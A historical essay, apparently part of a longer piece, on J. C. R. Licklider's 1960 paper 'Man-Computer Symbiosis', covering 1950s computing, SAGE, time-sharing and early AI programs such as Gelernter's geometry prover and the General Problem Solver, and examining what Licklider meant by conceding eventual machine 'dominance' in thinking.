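# Licklider's forecast that human-computer partnership would be an interim before machine dominance

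## Licklider and the computing of 1960

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990) used the term "man-computer symbiosis" for a close working partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together in real time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he explained why nobody had such a partnership yet and listed what engineers would have to build first. He also granted that machines alone would, in the distant future, do most thinking better than people, but he expected a "fairly long interim" before then in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances.

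Licklider wrote the paper when scientists usually waited hours or days for a computer to answer a question. Much of it makes sense only if the reader knows about those delays and about his indirect path from studying hearing to spending his days at a computer with a screen.

### From hearing to computers

Licklider earned his first degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 1937, majoring in psychology, mathematics and physics. For his doctorate at the University of Rochester, he measured electrical activity in the brains of animals as they heard tones. He moved to Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory in 1942, according to *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (Fano, 1998), a memoir by an MIT colleague whose computing project Licklider later funded. Wartime aircrews could not make out what people were telling them over the radio, so Licklider distorted speech in many ways and measured how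 much of it listeners still understood. His most surprising result was that listeners could follow speech rather well even after he had clipped the wave so severely that only the timing of its zero crossings remained.

After World War II, Licklider joined the weekly discussions that the mathematician Norbert Wiener held on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He moved to MIT in 1950 and tried to model how the brain handles sound, using a laboratory full of analog computers, which represent quantities by voltages instead of digits. These machines were too inflexible for the models he wanted, so he began to look at digital ones.

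Air defence work brought Licklider into close contact with computers. He took part in Project Charles, an MIT study of how to defend the United States against Soviet bombers, and later recalled its makeup as one psychologist and twenty physicists. The study led to the founding of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he helped to run a group that worked on how to present information to the people operating the new equipment. The laboratory's experimental system used a computer called Whirlwind, which displayed radar tracks on large cathode-ray tubes. An operator could point a light gun at a spot on the screen to select it. Fano reasonably gives this experience some weight, because the first powerful digital computer Licklider encountered closely had a screen and responded while he sat there. Most people who encountered computers in the 1950s did not do so in this way.

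Wesley Clark, who designed a later Lincoln machine called the TX-2, urged Licklider to come and work at it for a couple of hours every day, but Licklider does not seem to have done so. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), recorded near the end of his life, he said that he never got hours on the Lincoln computers. He did come away from them convinced that he had to have a computer.

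In 1957 Licklider left MIT for Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm of acoustical consultants with perhaps forty employees, on the understanding that it would buy him a digital computer. The first one, a small machine called the LGP-30, was a disappointment. Licklider already had a model running on an analog computer that solved the problem thirty times a second and displayed the result, so he could turn the knobs and see what happened. The same model took two and a half days to run on the LGP-30, with machine errors, which was too slow for him to adjust it and watch the effect. He did learn to program on the LGP-30, and in 1959 BBN acquired the first PDP-1, a small computer with a screen and a light pen whose makers had come from Lincoln Laboratory. Licklider and his colleagues sat at its console, changing their programs as they went, and kept it running day and night.

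In October 1962, two and a half years after his paper on symbiosis appeared, Licklider went to the Pentagon as the first head of what became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), part of the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, the office had more money for computing research than all other federal funding agencies combined. He took the job on condition that he could spend the money mainly in university laboratories and on work not tied to a particular military use. This gave him a chance to bring about the first half of his forecast, the partnership between people and computers. In Fano's judgement, the research programme he launched there was the one he had outlined in 1960.

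### Days between question and answer

Most large computers of the time used batch processing. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how a user punched a program onto cards, took them to a computer centre and left them with an operator, then came back for a printout later that day or some days later. This kept an expensive machine busy around the clock, but users never operated it themselves.

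Programmers waited a long time for results even at well-equipped places. At the start of 1959 John McCarthy, then at MIT, wrote a memo to the director of the university's computation centre, *A Quick Service Computer* (McCarthy, 1959), in which he put the centre's response time at 3 to 36 hours. A programmer looking for a mistake might need to inspect about twenty places in the computer's memory, where what he found in one determined where he looked next. Using a separate run for each would take at least sixty hours, so he had the machine print a thousand places at once, read the twenty he needed, and ignored the rest. Three years later, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) still estimated in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* that under batch processing each error in a program usually took several hours to remove, if not a whole day.

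Licklider illustrated the same complaint with a commander who wants a computer's help in directing a battle. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The battle is over by the time he receives the result, a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation.

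The calculation in this story takes less than a minute of a schedule that runs for more than a week. The commander would still have lost the battle with a computer ten times as fast. He needed to ask a half-formed question, see the result, and change the question while he was still thinking about it. Licklider could do something like that at his PDP-1, but that was a small computer. He considered any large computer of the day too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought.

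Licklider and others wanted to spread the cost of a computer among many users through time-sharing. Each user sits at a console, and the computer runs each person's program in turn for a short burst, returning to it within about a fifth of a second. People read, think and type slowly compared with a computer, so each user can still get a prompt reply.

McCarthy hoped to cut the computer's response time at MIT to about one second for some purposes. The first demand for time-sharing came from programmers tired of debugging by batch, according to the *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, which describes a later system. Licklider wanted more from time-sharing than quicker debugging. He pictured a "thinking center", ten or fifteen years off, that would combine a library with a shared computer, and then a network of such centres joined by communication lines.

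In 1960 very little of this existed. At BBN, Licklider's group divided the PDP-1's single screen into quarters and gave one to each user, mostly to prove that it could be done, since the computer had almost no power to share. MIT's experimental system in 1962 could serve three people at typewriters while a batch job ran in the background. Even so, Corbató and colleagues noticed that users' expectations changed quickly. Once people were used to a computer that replied, they found a delay of a fraction of a minute as exasperating as talking to somebody who speaks very slowly.

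One enormous exception to all this waiting was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network that grew out of work at Lincoln Laboratory. Radars sent their reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into a picture of the sky and worked out courses for fighters to intercept the bombers. Each centre had more than a hundred operator stations that showed the results on screens. The first of these computers went into service on 1 July 1958, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 direction centres and 3 higher-level combat centres at full deployment in 1963. IBM, which built the computers, cites a common estimate of about 8 billion dollars for the total cost. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat by 1963, so the network's military value was already doubtful. SAGE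 proved that people and a computer could work on the same problem as it unfolded, although Licklider thought that "semi-automatic" systems used their operators for the wrong things.

### What "artificial intelligence" meant

Artificial intelligence in 1960 was a small research field with a new name. The name goes back to a 1956 summer research project at Dartmouth College, proposed the year before (McCarthy, *Of Historical Interest*). The field had produced a handful of programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles, played chess or recognised simple patterns, several of which Licklider cited in his paper. Each did one kind of task, on problems that somebody had already stated in a form the computer could use. One of the better-known programs, developed at IBM, proved theorems in school geometry. McCarthy (1978) recalled advising on it and said that it began from an idea of Marvin Minsky,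 a fellow founder of the field. McCarthy's own main contribution of those years, the Advice Taker of 1958, was still a proposal for a program that would reason from facts about the world written as sentences in a formal language.

Licklider knew this work at first hand. He had hired Minsky and McCarthy as consultants at BBN, where McCarthy was also among those pressing for time-sharing. The people at the PDP-1 who hoped to build thinking machines were largely the same people who hoped to build machines that would help humans think.

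### The paper of March 1960

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* was the first article in the first issue of *IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics*, dated March 1960. The IRE was the Institute of Radio Engineers, and "human factors" meant the study of fitting machines to the people who operate them. Licklider helped organise that field as well as contributing to it, and soon afterwards he became president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists. The editors received the manuscript on 13 January and a revised version five days later. The paper runs to eight pages and contains no experiment in the usual sense. Most of it describes a division of labour between people and computers, then lists the hardware and software needed to make it work.

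In a footnote on the first page of "Man-Computer Symbiosis", Licklider credited the Air Force Office of Scientific Research with most of the support for the background work. He had also presented the idea to the Air Force before publishing it. According to the entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, it began with a 1957 proposal for a "Truly SAGE System", a network of information centres for scientists and engineers, and a November 1958 oral report already titled "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Licklider rewrote this material for general scientific readers in the 1960 paper, though some of its origins still show, as in the battle example. In the 1988 interview, he said the paper did not come out of any particular research. He called it a statement of a general notion, based on some records he had kept of how he spent his working time.

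The forecast takes up one paragraph, near the end of the introduction. Licklider began by saying that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thought it entirely possible that electronic or chemical machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusive to it. He noted that existing programs could already rival people in restricted areas, and that a more general program might follow. To avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he thought it worthwhile to grant "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Cerebration means thinking, so he was granting that machines would think better than people, and the paragraph does not mention machines ruling them.

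Licklider was more confident about the interim than about the end of the partnership. He had qualified the end with "probably" and "possible", but he wrote that there "will nevertheless be" a fairly long interim in which people and computers "working together in intimate association" would make the main intellectual advances. He based its length on the estimate of a study group examining the Air Force's future research problems, which expected that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Counting from 1960, that left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that those years ought to be, intellectually, the most creative and exciting in human history.

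## What Licklider meant by symbiosis

Licklider used "symbiosis" to mean a closer partnership than simply working at a computer screen. He wrote in 1960 that there were many man-machine systems but as yet no man-computer symbioses, even though SAGE's operators had been at their consoles for more than a year and he was spending much of his own time at the PDP-1. He expected this closer partnership to produce the main intellectual advances of the interim.

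### Who directs and who helps

Licklider explained the idea by placing it between two others. At one end was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from a 1954 paper by J. D. North of the British aircraft firm Boulton Paul. The operator of such a system makes all the decisions. He starts and steers the action, fits the parts together and supplies the standard for judging the result. The machine only extends his arm, as a crane does, or his eye, as a telescope does. Licklider would not call this symbiosis, because the system contained only one organism and all the help went to the person.

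Full artificial intelligence was at the other end, with machines thinking alone and no person in the system to give or receive help. Licklider did not say who would set the machines' goals. Elsewhere in the paper, he predicted that computers would in time devise their own procedures for achieving "stated goals", so he may have assumed that a person would still state them.

Engineers had meanwhile built systems that belonged at neither end. They set out to automate a whole job, found parts of it that they could not automate, and assigned those parts to people. Licklider called the result a "semi-automatic" system and suggested that North might call it a "humanly extended machine". He did not say who sets the goals in such a system. Presumably the designers do, and they write most of the criteria into the program, so the operator gives direction only in cases the program does not cover. Licklider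 admitted that every man-made system exists to help somebody, if only people outside it, but the operators in a semi-automatic system were there more to help than to be helped.

Licklider had been using the word "symbiosis" since 1958 to argue against full automation. In a symbiosis, the person sets the goals, proposes the hypotheses, chooses the criteria and judges the results. The computer does the routine work that leads up to a decision, and it may also expose a flaw in the person's reasoning or suggest what to do next. The computer depends on the person to handle situations that its program does not cover.

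The person's duties look much like those of North's extended man, who also supplied the direction and the criterion, so the difference has to lie in what the computer does. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, takes Licklider to be describing a colleague rather than a better tool. He invited that reading. He wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and he imagined dealing with it much as one deals with another engineer, but one who was also a precise draftsman and a very fast calculator. But this colleague never chooses the problem or makes the final decision. For most of the duties Licklider listed for the computer, a fast and tireless research assistant would be a fairer comparison.

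Licklider's remarks on programming languages are more helpful. He observed that people tell a computer which steps to take and in what order, but tell another person what to achieve and let him work out the steps. Few people would set off from Boston to Los Angeles with every turn written out. Paraphrasing Wiener, Licklider described the traveller as continually trying to reduce the distance left to go.

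Licklider saw two ways to let people instruct computers by goals. Researchers could write programs that search for their own procedures, though these had so far amounted only to demonstrations. Or they could supply ready-made routines, which the operator would call up by name and string together as he went along. The routines would let the operator work much faster but leave all the decisions to him, while a program that searched for its own procedure would make some of them itself. He presented both as routes to real-time cooperation, so his "symbiosis" seems to cover anything from a very responsive tool to a junior colleague.

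### The two aims

Computers in 1960 solved problems that people had already stated, using procedures written in advance. A program could take different branches depending on an intermediate result, but the programmer had to foresee every branch. If anything else came up, the computer stopped until the programmer extended the program. Licklider did not think this was always a drawback. He thought programming could discipline a person's thinking, and that anyone who could think a problem through in advance did not need symbiosis.

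One of Licklider's two main aims for symbiosis was to bring computers into formulative thinking, which means working out what the problem is. He credited the French mathematician Poincaré with the remark that the question is not what the answer is but what the question is. Many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and Licklider expected people to solve them faster by trial and error with a computer. A person would try an idea, the computer would turn up a flaw or an unexpected consequence, and the person would revise the idea and try again. He thought other problems could not be formulated at all without a computer.

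The other aim was to make computers useful in decisions that cannot wait. A military commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision, and his battle could end before a printout arrived. Licklider did not think everybody in authority needed symbiosis. He supposed that a corporation president would take it up only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences, and computer specialists could deal with the machine for him.

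Licklider called the two aims closely related, but a system could be very good at real-time work and give no help at all with formulating problems. For example, it could help an air-defence crew that knows exactly what to ask and needs the answer within minutes, but be no use to a scientist with no deadline who is still working out what to ask about old data.

### SAGE and Sabre

SAGE came close to being such a system. In 1958 Licklider complained to the Air Force that SAGE's designers had first planned it to be very largely automatic, and had added most of the operators to do tasks that proved impractical for the computer. He said it was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine" to give a preview of the systems he hoped for. He repeated the criticism in his 1960 passage on semi-automatic systems, without naming SAGE.

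Everett, Zraket and Bennington describe the operators' role more favourably in *Sage*. All three had worked on the system, and SAGE centres gave their description to visitors, so it was unlikely to dwell on the dull jobs. In their account, some operators relayed the computer's output by telephone or radio to weapons and neighbouring installations, while others recognised certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the time could. The most important work was tactical judgment, such as identifying an aircraft or deciding which weapons to commit. The computer could prepare special displays for these decisions at the operator's request, and it refreshed the screens every two and a half seconds.

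The operator reading output down a telephone line fits Licklider's complaint perfectly. The officer deciding whether to send up a fighter fits it less well, because the computer prepares the way for a judgment that he makes. Licklider seems to have recognised this, since he mentioned SAGE favourably later in the 1960 paper. He was describing how the contributions of person and computer might blend until nobody could separate them, for example when a computer suggests a course of action that agrees with the person's own intuition. He noted that this example was not far-fetched, because SAGE already suggested courses of action.

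But even that officer had little chance to formulate anything. The question of what an aircraft was and what to send against it had been set before he sat down. A program of 75,000 instructions controlled all the automatic operations, and the operator worked through the buttons and displays it provided. If the computer rejected one of his actions, a small tube on the console could show him the reason. The operators were closely coupled to a computer in real time, which met one of Licklider's aims but did almost nothing to achieve the other.

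Sabre, the airline reservation system that American Airlines and IBM developed, is an even clearer case. Licklider did not discuss it in 1960, when it was not yet running. According to IBM, its engineers drew on what they had learned from SAGE, and the name stood for "Semi-Automated Business Research Environment". Before Sabre, airline agents tracked customers' flights on handwritten cards. History of Information's *American Airlines Develops SABRE, the First Online Reservation System* dates the start of operations to 1964 and describes two mainframes that handled seats and passenger records, connected by telephone lines to terminals in more than 50 cities.

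An agent at a Sabre terminal could get a prompt answer from a large computer, which few people could do in the early 1960s, and no longer had to handle the cards. But every agent followed the same fixed procedure, entering a request much as a radar fed a position into SAGE, and the computer applied rules that other people had settled. Nobody used Sabre to work out what question to ask. Licklider would surely have admired the engineering, but by his own test neither Sabre nor the card system it replaced was a symbiosis.

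### Where the time went

Licklider's evidence that a symbiosis would be worth building was a small study of himself. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific or technical work, like those industrial engineers made of factory workers, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that record-keeping had become his main activity, so he cut back the detail.

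Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Finding information took him longer than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but could see the relationships immediately once the graphs were finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how speech becomes harder to understand as noise increases, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He admitted with some embarrassment that he often chose what to work on according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

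He told a similar story in his 1988 interview with Aspray and Norberg. One of his graduate students, Jerry Elkind, had plotted the results of his experiments on a stack of graph paper, and neither of them could see a pattern by going through it. They marked the data points with heavy blobs, laid out about a hundred sheets on the floor of an MIT building, and redirected the people walking through. When they looked down from a mezzanine, the pattern was obvious.

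Licklider's diary shows that at least one capable scientist spent most of his working time on tasks a machine might do, and let those tasks influence his choice of problems. The speech example is convincing because anyone who has tried to combine other people's data will recognise it. The figure of 85 per cent is less certain, because Licklider was the only subject, the only observer and the person who decided what counted as thinking, and he knew the sampling was inadequate. He was hardly neutral, either, since he moved to BBN that same year to get a computer. He hoped his case was not typical but feared that it was. Nobody can work out from his notes what the figure would have been for a chemist, or even for Licklider in another year.

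Even if the figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would have cut a 100-hour task to 15 hours. Licklider would have worked at most between six and seven times as fast, which is still a large gain. This estimate assumes that he would have spent no time telling the computer what to do, although he had spent hours instructing his assistant. It also assumes that preparation and insight are separate activities. Licklider gave a reason to doubt this second assumption in 1988, when he said that before quite finishing such work "you knew how it was going to come out", so some of the thinking apparently happened during the plotting.

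The most important limit for the forecast is that Licklider's diary measured only how a person working with the tools of 1957 spent his time. The result bears on whether a person with a computer would do better than a person without one, but it is no evidence that the pair would do better than a computer alone. In the summary of the 1960 paper, Licklider stayed within this limit and predicted only that the partnership would work much more effectively than "man alone". In 1957, when he proposed his "Truly SAGE System", he had gone further and written that scientists and machines together would make a more effective system than either could alone. He had good reasons, other than the diary, to believe that of the machines he knew.

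### The division of labour

The diary suggested which work to hand over to computers, and Licklider compared the abilities of people and computers to decide what people should keep. Computers were very fast and accurate, but they could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed their programs rigidly. People were slow and error-prone, but they had many nerve channels working in parallel and could change their plans when new information came in. Licklider used these differences to divide the work between people and computers, as the following table shows for each part of the work.

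| Part of the work | The person | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sets them and supplies the motivation | No part |
| Hypotheses | Proposes them, and thinks of mechanisms, procedures and models | Turns them into testable models and tests them against data |
| Questions | Asks them | Answers them, runs simulations and displays the results |
| Data | Indicates roughly which data to use and approves the computer's selection | Transforms, interpolates, extrapolates and plots, in several ways if the person is unsure what he wants |
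| Evaluation | Defines the criteria, judges the computer's contributions and guides the line of thought | Makes elementary evaluations of proposed actions where there is enough basis for formal statistics |
| Diagnosis, matching patterns, spotting what is relevant | Leads | Does as much as it profitably can, with "a clearly secondary status" |
| The unexpected | Handles rare situations and fills gaps in the solution or the program | Has no suitable routine |

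Licklider also relied on the person's vague memory. The person would recall that somebody did some possibly relevant work around 1947 and have an idea which journals might have printed it. Licklider described the human contributions in general as "approximate and fallible, but leading".

Licklider considered handling rare situations one of the human operator's most important functions in the systems of his day. Each possible mishap is very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. If a thousand different mishaps each have one chance in five thousand of happening, for instance, the chance that something will go wrong is roughly one in five. Someone who can improvise has to be there because no programmer can write a routine for every mishap.

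In a 1988 interview with Aspray and Norberg, Licklider summed up the division of work between people and computers as "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search for a solution without guaranteeing one, whereas an algorithm is a procedure that somebody can write out completely. People would do the heuristic work, and computers would do the parts that, as he put it, you could see exactly how to get a computer to do.

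This summary leaves out part of the human role, since setting a goal and caring whether anyone reaches it are not really matters of heuristics. Heuristics were also not exclusive to people. By 1963 Licklider's own office at the Pentagon was paying Minsky's group at MIT to work on heuristics for computers, among other things. And if the computer's share is whatever people know how to program, it grows each time they learn to program something new. Licklider had allowed for some change in the division of work in 1960, when he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

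### The fig tree and the wasp

The paper opens with the example of the fig tree and the wasp *Blastophaga*, the only insect that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider wrote that the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food.

Figs and the wasps that pollinate them are an especially strong example of mutual dependence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Genomic evidence of prevalent hybridization throughout the evolutionary history of the fig-wasp pollination mutualism*) estimate that the partnership is about 75 million years old. They call it perhaps the most extreme and ancient known case of a plant and its pollinator depending on each other. They also found signs that wasps have frequently switched from one kind of fig to another, so the partnership in general has lasted much longer than many of the particular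 pairings.

Licklider's example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it is an awkward fit for the human-computer partnership, since he expected the partnership to end with machines alone dominant. The dependence was also unequal from the start. People could think without computers, if slowly, while a computer in 1960 did nothing useful until somebody had programmed it. It is fair to ask whether a partnership that one side will outgrow should be called symbiosis.

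The definition of symbiosis that Licklider quoted from a Webster's dictionary, "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms", requires a close association between unlike organisms but sets no condition on how long it lasts. Under Webster's entry *Symbiosis*, which uses nearly the same words, the two sides need not both depend on the arrangement. The association is ordinarily an advantage or a necessity "to one or both", and in a broad sense the term includes parasites. Biologists use it just as broadly. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* starts from De Bary's definition, "the living together of unlike organisms", and warns that even a mutually beneficial partnership is always liable to break down, because natural selection favours a partner that contributes less.

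Two organisms can depend on each other completely until one evolves to live without the other. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, studied two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each of which needed an amino acid that only the other could make. In undisturbed cultures, both strains were still present after about 80 generations. The researchers exposed 96 other cultures to high salt or a toxic chemical, and all of them shrank towards extinction. In the 78 that recovered, only one strain was left, the same one every time, and it had evolved a way to do without its partner's amino acid. This was an artificial pair under lethal stress, so the result can't be used to predict when computers might stop needing people.

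Termites went through something similar over a far longer period. Lower termites carry single-celled organisms called flagellates in their gut, but the lineage that led to the higher termites lost them altogether. *What Kills the Hindgut Flagellates of Lower Termites* describes this loss and adds that the partners in this kind of symbiosis are generally not equal.

Fig trees depend less on wasps than Licklider's opening suggests. Common-type cultivated figs fruit without pollination, while Smyrna-type figs need pollen, according to *Analysis of genetic diversity of Tunisian caprifig (Ficus carica L.) accessions*. This is only a small exception, because fruit alone does not give the tree offspring. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) report a bigger one in *Polyembryonic or Apomictic Seeds Enable Fig Trees to Establish New Populations*. They grew a wild Chinese species, *Ficus gasparriniana*,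 in a Shanghai greenhouse with no male flowers and no suitable wasps. After three years it produced seeds from the mother plant's own tissue, and the seedlings later produced fertile seeds of their own. The wasp has no comparable way to reproduce without figs.

So Licklider could use the word "symbiosis" and still expect the partnership to end. His example of the fig tree is harder to defend, because it suggests two partners that will always need each other. His definition also requires the organisms to be dissimilar, which raises a difficulty he did not discuss. He expected cooperation to be valuable because people and computers were good at different things. A computer that learned to do the person's share of the work would become less dissimilar, even if the two kept working closely together.

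## What Licklider conceded to machines

Licklider conceded that computers would one day learn to do most of the person's share of the work. Any judgment of how much he conceded depends on a few phrases in one paragraph of the 1960 paper.

Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably" not the final arrangement, which left some chance that it would be permanent. He called it "entirely possible" that machines would outdo the brain but gave no date, so no delay could prove him wrong. He also put "machines" in quotation marks and said they might be electronic or chemical, so his forecast did not depend on the digital computer in particular.

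Licklider limited the claim again to "most of the functions we now consider exclusively within [the human brain's] province". This leaves some functions to people, though he never named them. The word "now" refers to 1960, when few people would still have considered arithmetic exclusively human.

The concession itself has almost none of these hedges. Licklider granted "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and only the date is vague. He had moved from what was possible to what he would grant, which is understandable, because people often concede a point they only half believe in order to get on with the discussion. His move from "most of the functions" to "machines alone" is harder to justify. Suppose machines outdid people in nine functions out of ten, but people were still better at noticing that a problem made no sense as stated. A person and a machine might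 then think better together than the machine would alone. Licklider needed the remaining functions to be unimportant, or machines to take them over too, and he argued for neither.

### Three meanings of dominance

"Dominance" could mean that machines think better than people, that they no longer need people to think, or that they hold power over people. A machine can be dominant in one of these senses but not another. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anybody, but it needs somebody to enter the sum. A weak chess program chooses every move without help but loses to a decent player. Drivers obey traffic lights, which do not think.

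Licklider granted that machines would think better than people, and without a human partner. He used "machines alone" twice in the paragraph, in the concession and in reporting the Air Force study group's estimate. He did not say how far this independence would go. The study group was interested in thinking "of military significance", so it presumably had in mind machines working on the Air Force's problems. The safest reading is that machines would not need people's help with the thinking. Licklider was sure only that people would set the goals in the early years, and he left open who would choose what to think about later.

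Licklider's "dominance" did not imply power over people, any more than a company's dominance of the typewriter market does. He did not discuss who would make decisions after the partnership ended.

Licklider seemed to go further in 1988, when he told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy had mainly been interested in artificial intelligence, whereas he had expected an interval "between man's thinking about himself and machines taking over". "About himself" makes little sense here and is probably a mistake for "by himself". With that correction, Licklider was describing a progression in which people first think by themselves, then think with computers, and finally machines take over. The most natural reading is that they take over the thinking. Nothing in his answer suggests alarm, and he immediately added that quite a few people around him had expected something really great to happen.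 He made this offhand remark 28 years after the paper, so it is weak evidence for what he meant in 1960, and it certainly does not show that he had forecast rule by machines.

### Gelernter's geometry program

Licklider supported his concession with programs that already existed. He gave the most detail about IBM's program for school geometry, which Herbert Gelernter wrote for the IBM 704 computer. Licklider reported that it proved theorems at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors.

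Gelernter's theorem-proving program worked backwards from the statement to be proved. It looked for rules that would yield the statement, then treated whatever those rules required as new goals, or subgoals. It repeated the process until it had traced every subgoal back to something given or already known. Working forwards, by deriving everything that follows from what is given until the theorem turns up, can take practically forever because most of the results are useless.

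Working backwards produces many subgoals that are false and so cannot be proved. Gelernter therefore gave the program a diagram in the form of coordinates, and the program discarded any subgoal that was false in the diagram.

A textbook theorem illustrates the method. Any point on an angle's bisector is equally far from the angle's two sides. The corner of the angle is B, the point is D, and perpendiculars from D meet the two sides at A and C. The task is to prove that AD equals CD. In an example diagram, AB and CB are 4 units long, AD and CD are 3, and BD is 5.

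1. AD and CD would be equal if each were equal to BD. In the diagram AD is 3 and BD is 5, so the program discards this subgoal.
2. AD and CD would also be equal if they were matching sides of two congruent triangles, meaning triangles of the same size and shape. Triangles ABD and CBD pass this test in the diagram, so their congruence becomes the new subgoal.
3. Two triangles are congruent if they have two equal angles and an equal matching side. The angles at B are equal because BD bisects the whole angle, which is given.
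4. The angles at A and C are equal because both are right angles, which is also given.
5. The side BD belongs to both triangles. Nothing is left to prove, and steps 2 to 5 in reverse order are the proof.

Discarding subgoals in this way is safe because the diagram fits everything the theorem takes as given. Anything that follows from the givens must be true in the diagram, so a statement that is false there cannot be part of the proof. But two lines may be equal in the diagram only because of how it was drawn, so the program still had to prove each surviving subgoal from the rules.

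Licklider did not say which errors the program shared with the students. A program that applies correct rules should not prove a false theorem, so he presumably meant false starts and failures to find a proof. The comparison is fair in that a good student also works back from the conclusion and glances at the figure. But people had given the program its rules, its diagram and the theorem to prove. Geometry is also an unusually favourable subject, because few others come with a picture that exposes so many bad ideas so easily.

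### The General Problem Solver

Licklider based his hope of getting beyond restricted areas on the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. They presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. They had asked college sophomores to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they wrote the program to describe as closely as possible what the students did.

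Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares its current state with its goal, picks the most important difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation cannot be used yet, making it usable becomes a new goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which his car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff that he needs one, so he looks for a way to communicate and arrives at the telephone.

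Before the program could do this in any subject, a person had to list the kinds of object involved, the operations allowed on them, and the kinds of difference that mattered, ranked by importance. In logic, the program also received a table of which operations affected which differences.

In one example, the program had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into the equivalent "(Q or P) and R".

| Expression so far | Main difference from the target | Operation that reduces it |
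|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The bracket has "if... then" where the target has "or" | Replace "if A then B" with "not A, or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

The program went through 16 goals to make these three changes. In the second row, it first tried a different rule, which applies only to an expression containing "or". Using that rule would have required turning the "if... then" into an "or", which was the difference it was trying to remove, so it moved on to the next rule.

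The same method could prove a simple identity in trigonometry, that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. A student who knows to turn everything into sines and cosines needs about three lines. The program needed 33 goals, because nobody had programmed that trick into it and it could not learn it.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method. The program dropped some of a problem's details, solved the simplified version, and used that solution as a plan for the original. This can greatly reduce searching. If every step offers ten choices, there are a million ways to take six steps, but only two thousand to consider if a plan divides them into two separate stretches of three. In the example they printed, the program's first plan failed when it put the details back, and the second one worked.

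Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because they had separated its methods of solving problems from its facts about any subject. This was a real advance on their earlier Logic Theorist, whose methods were closely tied to logic. But "general" meant that the same methods could serve several subjects once somebody had described each one in the right form. In the paper they worked through logic and trigonometry, which both involve rewriting formulas by fixed rules. They also suggested how chess might be described in the same terms, but said no chess or checkers program yet made essential use of replacing a goal with easier ones.

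They acknowledged that the printed examples followed the correct path and left out most of the trial and error. They expected that, past a certain point, most of the program's effort would have to go into discovering special methods for particular subjects, which it could barely begin to do. They had "some hope" that the program might manage everyday common sense.

Simon sometimes made much bolder claims than Licklider. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter on the General Problem Solver, quotes Simon as saying that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". Licklider wrote only that the program "may remove some of the restrictions". His caution was justified, since the program never progressed to real-world problems.

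### From narrow programs to most of the mind

Licklider did not set out his reasoning formally, but it comes to this:

1. Programs already rival people in restricted areas.
2. A general program may remove some of the restrictions.
3. Therefore, machines may in due course outdo the brain in most of its functions.

As evidence of existing programs, Licklider cited a dozen publications on proving theorems, solving problems, playing chess and recognising patterns such as printed letters. Some of these described plans rather than working programs. For example, Claude Shannon's 1950 chess paper was a proposal, and the biographical sketch *Allen Newell* describes Newell's 1955 chess paper as an outline of a design.

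Even if every program had worked well, rivalling people falls far short of outdoing them. A program that kept pace with teenagers in one school subject was impressive for 1959, but it was little evidence of how machines would compare with Gelernter. The successes also came from subjects that people had already reduced to exact rules, which are a biased sample of what brains do. Nobody in 1960 could say whether the same methods would extend to understanding a conversation or choosing a research topic.

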